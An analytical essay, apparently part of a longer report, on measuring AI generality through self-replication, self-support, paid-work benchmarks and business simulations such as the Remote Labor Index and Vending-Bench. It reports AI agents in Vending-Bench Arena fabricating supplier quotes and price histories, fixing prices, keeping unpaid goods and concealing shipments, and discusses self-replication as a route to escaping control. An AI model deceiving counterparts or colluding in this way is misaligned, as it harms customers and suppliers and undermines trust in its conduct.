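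Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds a limit that matters more for reproduction. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to hold it, so the copies did not include the model and could not have made further copies without the server.

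### Agents that had to earn their keep

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could support themselves on the open internet. They gave six agents memory, tools and access to payment services, assigned them no task, and followed them for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. Every use of a language model came out of a budget that started at $600, and an agent with no budget left counted as dead.

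No agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. On 9 May, about halfway through, the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by one of the agents, sami. It was the first income any agent had earned by itself, and it equalled eight hours of the allowance.

The agents caused some of the failure themselves. One accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who the sender was. Masumori and colleagues observe that a language model that competently solves a problem it is given is markedly weaker at finding the problems it needs to solve to keep itself going. This is the best argument for a self-support test, because most benchmarks supply the problem and so cannot detect that weakness.

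The environment also explains some of the failure. Websites require phone verification and use puzzles designed to keep programs out. A competent person with no phone, identity papers or bank account would also struggle to earn $15 a day online. But people helped the agents by opening accounts for them, repairing breakdowns and adding features they requested. The experiment had no control group that could separate the effect of the barriers from the effect of the help.

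Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what lasting self-support would require. An agent breaks even over a given period if

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry,

where E[R] is its expected revenue and the costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. To persist by copying, it also has to start new copies faster than others shut them down, which is the software equivalent of a birth rate above the death rate.

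Qu and colleagues think such agents may be possible soon, but in April 2026 they found little evidence that any could support themselves for long. Small early mistakes carry over into later steps, so long jobs fail more often than short ones. An agent that changes its own memory or strategy to suit new conditions may also get worse at things it used to do well.

Evaluators also lacked tests that measured revenue and costs together. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If it ran day and night at $1 an hour, a low rate that they quote for a different system, it would have cost $168 and made a profit of about $32. At $2 an hour, it would have lost about $136.

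### Viruses, joke currencies and locked servers

Computer viruses and worms are the clearest false positives, because they copy themselves without any intelligence. The Slammer worm of 2003 was only 376 bytes long. It infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, and at first the number infected doubled every 8.5 seconds. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of an AI replicator on household devices to take days to double. Slammer would rank far higher on growth rate, partly because it had no model weights to copy. Primates with larger brains tend to breed more slowly, and size similarly slows the copying of large models.

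A defender of the criterion can reply that Slammer exploited one flaw in one company's software and could not infect machines without it. Zhou and Freeman make the same contrast, arguing that an AI replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. A copying test across many unfamiliar machines would distinguish such a model from Slammer. But it would mostly measure the ability to use unfamiliar machines, and an evaluator could learn much the same by asking the model to install any other difficult program on them.

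Testing whether an agent can support itself financially can also produce false passes. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can do this by being profitable in a single narrow field. Most existing agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets depend on one source of income, typically a meme coin, which people trade largely as a joke or a gamble. An agent whose income came from a popular coin would pass even if it could do little else.

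An AI system cannot copy itself or pay its own bills if its developer keeps the weights on guarded servers and gives it no money, so even a highly capable system can fail these tests. People also fail the literal copying test, since nobody can make a separate working copy of themselves.

A system may also have no aim to spread, and a measure of intelligence should not depend on whether a system has been told to look after itself. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In OpenLife, the agents' software came with standard instructions not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and told the agents they were artificial life. The agents' self-initiated activity then rose steeply, but the researchers made other changes during the run, so they cannot say how much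 of the rise came from the new wording.

### Testing for a hazard

Evaluators run replication tests mainly to find out whether a system could escape human control, not to rank systems by intelligence. Kinniment and colleagues wanted such measurements to guide decisions about security and monitoring. They warned that it may become much harder to put limits on what a system can do once it can replicate and adapt.

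A hazard test can reasonably make the task easy. A model that fails even with explicit instructions and unlocked machines is unlikely to succeed under harder conditions, so Zhou and Freeman treat their result as an upper bound on real-world success. Kurtzer's objections are strong against the claim that AI worms are about to spread, but weaker against using the test as an early warning. A hazard test should flag Slammer, even though Slammer would be a false pass on an intelligence test. Giving some models more help than others would also make scores on an intelligence test impossible to compare.

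*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) distinguishes the risk of self-replication from a high success rate at it. The paper measures how often and how severely more than 20 agents replicated out of control during realistic tasks. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

Replication scores are a bad target for developers. SOCK's formula includes stealth, so a developer could raise a model's R-score by making the model harder to detect. Similarly, an agent trained to maximise its income may discover that illegal work pays better, as Qu and colleagues note. A developer could also improve the results by using a smaller model, which is quicker to copy and cheaper to run but usually less capable. Training a model to refuse to spread would lower its score without making it less intelligent.

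### Hours for copying, months for self-support

Copying tests are fast enough to run on every new model. The UK AI Security Institute normally runs each task ten times, so 11 tasks take 110 runs. If each run took half an hour, one machine would finish in 55 hours and twenty machines in about three.

A self-support test takes much longer because income is irregular. OpenLife needed 85 days to produce one $5 sale, which is too little to estimate what any of the agents could earn. Suppose an agent's daily profit averages $1, with a standard deviation of $20. After 100 days, the standard error of its average profit is $20/√100, or $2, so the agent could easily appear to be losing money. Cutting the error to 50 cents takes 1,600 days, more than four years. Sixteen copies running side by side could supply the same amount of data in 100 days if they did not compete for the same customers.

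A hundred days is a long time in AI development. Masumori and colleagues kept adding tools and processes while OpenLife ran, so the agents that made the first sale differed somewhat from those that had used up the starting balance. One agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about three months after the published record ends.

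## Grading AI on samples of paid work

An agent that has to find its own customers may need months to show what it can earn. Evaluators can get an answer in days if they choose the jobs themselves. They take work that a professional has already done, give an AI system the same instructions and files, and compare the two results. The score is the share of jobs on which the AI's work is good enough.

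Paid work is good test material partly because clients commission it for the result, so most of it was never designed as a puzzle for machines. It is also varied. One job can require a worker to interpret a request, plan, operate software and notice mistakes, and there are thousands of kinds of job. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, connect this variety to general intelligence. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the new jobs they retrained for. An AI that could do all current remote work, without overfitting to the test, would probably have the general skills to learn jobs that do not exist yet. The condition about overfitting is needed because a set of separate programs, one for each existing job, could also do all current work but could not learn a new job.

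### Four proposals and their pass marks

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Most people's jobs can't be done entirely on a computer, so a full pass would require robots. Nilsson urged engineers to build general systems that could learn a job as a new employee does, rather than thousands of special-purpose programs.

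OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher standard than Nilsson's, since AGI must outperform people rather than do acceptable work, but it applies that standard only to "most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 of 100 occupations, and those 60 account for 30% of all wages. It would pass if "most" refers to occupations but fail if it refers to wages. A wage-weighted measure also changes as AI changes the economy. If AI made bookkeeping nearly free, bookkeeping would make up a smaller share of spending, and a system could score lower without becoming less capable.

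Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" in a 2025 interview. An employer tries out a worker for one to three months. If the employer then decides to hire the worker, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. Mann would call AI transformative once it passed for about half of a basket of jobs, weighted by money.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested a test lasting several days in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The subject, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including Zoom. A judge designs the work, which might be a period of training as a call centre operator followed by real calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Developers cannot tune a system to the job because the judge does not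 reveal it in advance, and the training period tests learning, which most benchmarks leave out. However, Ng does not specify how many jobs or judges to use, and success at call centre work is poor evidence that a system can do accounting.

Mann's and Ng's trials would include meetings, misunderstandings and changes of mind, but each result would take days or months of an employer's or judge's attention and cover only one job. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out the live employer so that they can cover hundreds of jobs.

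### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers and nurses, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations whose workers earn the most in total and that consist mainly of work at a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's own answer, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task took a professional about seven hours.

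To score a model, experts from the same occupation compare its answer with the professional's without knowing which is which. The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's answer as better than or as good as the professional's. When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 47.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

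A tie counts in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied on 20% of tasks and split the rest evenly, each would win 40%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%. GPT-5.5 scores well above that, and experts shown two unlabelled answers to tasks of this kind no longer prefer the professional's.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. Mazeika and colleagues began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They kept 43, removing those that involve physical labour (such as local photography), take time to show results (such as improving a website's search ranking), or produce work that evaluators could not easily inspect through a web page (such as back-end software).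 They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from other sources and discarding incomplete or unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

Each of the 240 projects is a whole commission. In one, the client wants a new version of an existing engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, delivered as a 3D model with photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. In another, the client supplies a voice recording and wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took the professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours, which raises the average to 28.9 hours.

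Three evaluators review each project's brief, input files, and the work produced by the professional and the AI. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the professional's, and the majority decides the result. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

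Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of reliable grading because nearly all the projects failed, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree on about 94% of them. The researchers also audited every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success, which protects against generous marking. They expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets harder to judge.

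At launch, the best agent, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables they analysed and incomplete work in 35.7%. Some agents produced an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes, or drew a house that changed shape from one view to the next. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

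The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. Mazeika and colleagues also add up the prices of the projects each agent completed, and by this measure Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Its six successes were worth an average of $287, less than half the average for the whole set. Weighting by price can also change the agents' ranking. GPT-5 completed four projects worth a total of $1,180, while xAI's Grok 4 completed five worth $858.

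Another of their measures, autoflation, is the percentage fall in the total cost of a set of projects when a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one. If a person charges $200 for one project and $600 for another, and an AI can do only the first, for $10, the total falls from $800 to $610, an autoflation of about 24%. The calculation leaves out the time a real client would have to spend checking the AI's deliverables, including the ones that fail.

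### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

Anthropic's Fable 5 raised the best automation rate to 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The early score fits 35 passes out of 218 and the later one fits 38 out of 240, so three of the last 22 projects apparently passed.

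By November the record had more than doubled again. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The uncertainty in such a score depends on the number of projects. If a system passes a share p of n projects, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For Fable 5, with p = 0.158 and n = 240, the margin is 4.6 percentage points, which gives a range of about 11% to 20%. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists scores to two decimal places but gives no margin of error for the automation rate.

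The margin of error is small enough to confirm the main trend but too large to support most of the finer rankings. Fable 5.2's 41.3% has a margin of 6.2 points, and its range does not come near Fable 5's. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by five projects, which could easily be luck. At launch the top six agents had passed six, five, five, four, three and two projects. To separate agents that nearly always fail, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare two AI deliverables and choose the one closer to completion. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With the human professionals fixed at 1,000, Manus rated 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, which means odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favor of Manus.

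The formula accounts only for chance variation in which projects were sampled, and it assumes they were drawn at random from all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues instead chose projects they could buy, inspect and standardise, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not remove the resulting bias.

### Why GPT-5.2 scored 71% on one test and 2.5% on the other

The three OpenAI models below have scores on both tests. The testers used different tools and settings, but the gaps between the scores are too wide for that to be the main explanation.

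| Model | GDPval win-or-tie rate | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval's answers are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a language model can produce largely by writing text and code. A large share of the Remote Labor Index is 3D design, architecture, video and audio, where a worker has to look at or listen to the result and correct it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check their own work this way. They describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web search, and do not dispute that models are near human parity on them.

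The items also differ in size. A GDPval task is a well-specified piece of a job, while an RLI project is everything the client paid for, and one bad component can make the whole project fail. The chances multiply, as with the stages of self-replication, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of handling each of 20 components acceptably would get all 20 right in 12% of projects.

Two reports from Epoch AI, a research group, show how much a result can depend on the scoring rule alone. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the graders' rubric. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)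 reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The leading models therefore score about two-thirds when partial credit is given and zero when only work at the employee standard counts. Partial credit matters more to an employer who can cheaply fix what the model gets wrong, while the pass rate matters more to one who wants to hand over the job without checking it. The pass rate is also closer to what the charter means by "highly autonomous".

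GPT-5.5's 85% on GDPval and 6% on RLI come from different samples of work and different pass marks, so neither is the definitive share of work the model could do. Anyone who uses paid work as the criterion for general intelligence has to defend their choice of sample and pass mark.

### An automated judge that passed too much

Human judging is the slow part of the Remote Labor Index. Three evaluators each spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each of 240 projects, so scoring one AI model takes about 137 hours of skilled work. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables in the appropriate software, inspects them as a client would and decides whether to accept the AI's version. The researchers set its threshold so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. Then they ran it on two newer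 models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge passed GPT-5.5's deliverables on 43 projects, while people passed them on 15. At least 28 of the judge's passes were wrong, even if the other 15 were all correct.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. GPT-5.5's entry for an architecture project included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge would notice this only by opening the 3D file and looking at the geometry. Poor work from older models was often obvious at a glance, which would explain why a threshold set on that work was too lenient for newer models.

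The test set-up may have made this worse. In the July runs, a second AI agent reviewed each deliverable and sent it back for revision until the agent approved it or the money ran out. Because this agent and the automated judge miss similar faults, the faults that remained after review were more likely to be ones the judge would miss too.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer could use it to check whether a new version is better than the last one, but not whether a system has reached the human level, because that depends on the absolute score. GDPval's automated grader has a milder version of the same weakness, agreeing with human experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

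### Long jobs were not harder

Researchers often summarise an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a task it can reliably complete, measured in human working time. The method assumes that work is harder for machines if it takes people longer. If this held for paid work in general, an evaluator could test a system on a few jobs of each length and estimate its performance on the rest.

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long the professional had taken, AI success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

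Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how people use its Claude models, found the more familiar pattern, in which success falls as tasks take humans longer. Both results can be right, because in a sample as mixed as the Remote Labor Index, the kind of work can hide the effect of its length. Suppose an AI completes 50% of short coding projects and 30% of long ones, and 5% of short music projects and none of the long ones. If the sample has 20 coding and 80 music projects that are short, and 80 coding and 20 music projects that are long, the AI completes 14 of the short projects and 24 of the long ones, even though length makes both kinds harder.

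The flat line is also based on little data, since Fable 5 had only 38 successes. If the researchers split the projects into four equal groups by length, each group's success rate would have a margin of error of about nine points, so a moderate slope could go unnoticed. The safer conclusion is that length is a poor guide to difficulty across different kinds of work, so an evaluator cannot use scores on coding jobs to estimate scores on music or architecture jobs of the same length.

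### Tools and budgets

People do paid work with professional software, so a fair test has to give the AI software too. The score therefore depends on the equipment as well as the model, as it does on ARC-AGI-3. In the original RLI set-up, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. For the July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip where the work needed one, and the AI critic. It also raised the spending limit to $50 for most models and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token (a word or piece of a word) and would otherwise have reached its limit before finishing.

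These decisions are sensible for measuring what a model can do at its best. But they mean the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and better equipment, and nobody has published how much each contributed. The limits are still low by human standards, since the average project cost its client around $600.

A limit in dollars also makes the score depend on prices. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newer models cost less to use than the versions before them. With a fixed budget per project, a cheaper model can make more attempts and revisions. A company could therefore raise its model's score by cutting the price, without changing the model.

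At these limits, running all 240 projects costs at most $12,000 for most models and $36,000 for Fable 5. The projects can run at the same time, and getting a score takes days or weeks, including human judging. That is far quicker than waiting for an agent to support itself, but Scale Labs still describes the manual evaluation as too slow and expensive for frequent testing.

### Work that the samples leave out

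An AI scores well on either test by producing finished work that meets current professional standards. Much intelligent activity never produces such work. Raising a child, settling a quarrel between neighbours and learning a language for pleasure all take general intelligence, but people aren't paid for them. The tests also include very little original research. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its sibling model Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which would add nothing to an automation rate because few people hire freelancers for that kind of work.

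The tests omit much paid work as well. The Remote Labor Index has no tutoring or project management, because projects that need a client or a team cannot be packaged as a fixed set of files. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the work they left out. But the index also omits back-end software, which makes AI look worse because coding is among the things current models do best. It is therefore hard to say whether the omissions help or hurt AI's results overall.

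Combining benchmarks does not yet fill the gaps. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 AI benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. These included 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of the 62 in education. Six of the 22 job families had no such occupation.

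A system could therefore pass falsely if it could complete any self-contained commission but couldn't discuss with the client what the commission should be. Such a system would quickly fail Ng's call centre trial. A system could also pass by overfitting, though the Remote Labor Index makes this harder by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private.

False fails are more awkward, because nearly every human being would fail this test. The 240 projects are the work of hundreds of specialists. A good jeweller could probably manage the engagement ring, but not the floor plan, the animated advertisement and the sound effects as well. Nobody has published the score of a single person who attempted all 240 projects. It might well be lower than Fable 5's 15.8%, and the person would still be generally intelligent. Mazeika and colleagues openly contrast their index, which compares AI with the combined skills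 of the remote workforce, with *A Definition of AGI*, which compares it with one well-educated adult. A score of 41.3% is less than half of the way to the workforce's level, but it may already be far above that of one adult.

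## Scoring AI by the money it makes

Scores on the Remote Labor Index cannot exceed 100%, and people have to choose the projects and judge the results. An agent's bank balance has no upper limit, and its work is judged by customers, who have a reason to judge carefully because they are spending their own money. The agent can't memorise the answers, because a business has no answer key. It has to decide what to sell, notice when a plan is failing and keep accurate accounts for months, and a serious weakness at any of these can wipe out the profit from the rest. A single sum of money can therefore reflect many abilities, which is useful in a measure of general intelligence.

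### Suleyman's million-dollar test

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* describes how the AI would devise an original product, plan how to sell it online, find a manufacturer and put the product on sale. Suleyman objected that the original Turing test doesn't show whether a system can plan, which these steps require. A fair version also has to require the AI to earn the money legally, since fraud might otherwise be the quickest route.

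Suleyman expected an AI to pass his test by mid-2025, but by December 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a pass. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, recently ran a trial with real money called Make Me a Million-Bench. Each agent starts a company with $1,000. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries, reports that all 15 companies lost money over 77 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to sell anything, with $698 in total sales, but its companies still lost an average of $203. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but lost the least, an average of $89, because it bought no advertising. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten both. Most new businesses make no profit in their first three days, so these losses are weak evidence of what the models could earn in a year.

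### Profit in the Microsoft and OpenAI agreements

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology have depended partly on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, so the two companies needed a definition that lawyers could apply. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that they had agreed OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This definition is useful in a contract because accountants can check a profit and neither company has to define intelligence.

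The definition works less well as a measure of intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, largely from advertising, and nobody took this as proof that its advertising software was generally intelligent. The definition also refers to profits that systems could generate, so someone would have to forecast them or wait years to see them. And if OpenAI decided to give its best system away, profits would fall without any change in what the system could do.

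The companies revised their agreement on 28 October 2025. Scientific American reports that a panel of independent experts must now verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including those made after the declaration, so less money now depends on its date. The panel restores the human judgment that a profit figure was supposed to replace, and its members will need their own criterion for AGI.

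### Vending-Bench 2

A simulated business gives a result much sooner than a real one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, and some runs collapsed. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, and so failed to stock the machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and later sent an emergency email about unauthorised fees. A short test of bookkeeping could easily have missed this kind of failure, because the damage came from how the model dealt with its earlier mistake.

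In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the model's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, or six for the newest models. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, five runs would cost $600 to $1,000.

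These are the leading results from the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September:

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 21.9 |
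| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18.5 |

GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money 31 times, while Suleyman's test requires only a tenfold increase. But turning $500 into several thousand dollars with a vending machine is much easier than turning $100,000 into a million, because the machine has a limited number of customers. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, so GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that.

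Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7's record by $245, but Andon Labs gives margins of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7. Five more runs of each could easily reverse their order.

A program with no general intelligence can also do well at this kind of business. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five AI agents on a network of vending machines, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of them did worse than a rule-based stock-control program. If profit alone were the measure of intelligence, that program would rank above four language models that can also write essays and debug software.

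### The July competition

Claude Opus 5 set its record of $11,182 in July 2026. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists this figure as the average for runs that Opus 5 played alone, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents it as the result of a competition between models. The competition was a separate test, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. In the 24 July round, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 third with about $3,200.

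Opus 5 invented rival quotes to get better prices from its suppliers. It proposed or joined schemes to fix prices, then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Models could report misconduct to management, but every report received the same automatic reply and nobody acted on it.

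Price-fixing can raise profits without any improvement in the service. Suppose two machines sell cans that cost $1 each. If they compete, they sell 200 cans a week between them at $1.50, for a joint profit of $100. If they agree to charge $2.50, they sell only 150 cans but make $225. The score of both models more than doubles, while customers pay more and get fewer drinks. (Breaking such an agreement may be treacherous, but it's good for the customers.)

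It is less clear how much the dishonesty contributed to the score. Over six competitive runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Refusing refunds therefore saved Opus 5 roughly $108 a run compared with its rival, which is small next to a balance of $7,000, and GPT-5.6 Sol still won. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing and deception than in earlier Claude models, together with a lower score, which suggests that dishonesty may help. Nobody has published runs of the same model playing with and without scruples, which would measure the effect directly.

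In September, Andon Labs found no collusion by Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four competitive games.

A scorer could exclude dishonest profits, but someone would then have to read thousands of messages per run and decide which claims were lies, making the test slower and more dependent on judges. This is probably still worth doing, because the raw balance depends on a model's honesty as well as its ability.

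### Real shops

Real customers are harder to predict than simulated ones, which follow rules that a programmer wrote. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent found specialist suppliers quickly but was poor at making money from them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, even though they made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes but began offering them again within days.

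The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. The shop did not make money overall. Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of the mistakes, and suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to give discounts.

Andon Labs later ran more machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven, with over $14,000 in total sales, and specifies that this was not profit. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the company's head, Lukas Petersson, as doubting that humans could now do much better than the office machine. Petersson has an interest in saying so, and the article includes no profit figure. A machine's earnings also depend heavily on its customers. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*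 (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded another AI-run machine, with hardware and software from Andon Labs, to give away its entire stock.

The company's most ambitious trial is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Its manager is an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude and started with $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test. Luna orders the stock, sets the prices, hires staff and draws up their shifts. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that Luna had just under $62,000 left after about four months. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000 and spent about $26,000 on AI computing, so it would have lost money even if its stock and rent had been free.

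The loss was therefore about $38,000, not $62,000, which was the amount left. Even $38,000 may leave out some of the shop's costs. If $25,000 came in and the balance fell by $38,000, Luna spent $63,000. Computing took $26,000 of that, and four months' rent would take another $30,000 at the $7,500 a month that Good Morning America reports. That would leave $7,000 for wages, stock and everything else, yet the founders said early on that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock. Either some of the rent was unpaid or some costs did not come out of Luna's budget. Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff, may have paid their wages separately. Anyone who wants to use profit as a score has to decide whose costs to include.

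The result also partly reflects the staff's work. Luna's plan was for customers to phone it for every price, but the employees overruled it and put price tags on the goods. One of them, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a "decent manager". The same AI might have done better with a better location or more useful products, or worse with less patient employees.

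### How many gamblers would pass

Luck can produce a profit as well. Suppose an agent with no business skill stakes its whole $100,000 on a fair bet, with a 10% chance of getting back $1 million and a 90% chance of getting nothing. If 1,000 such agents do this in Suleyman's test, about 100 will finish with $1 million. A developer could run all 1,000 and publish only one success.

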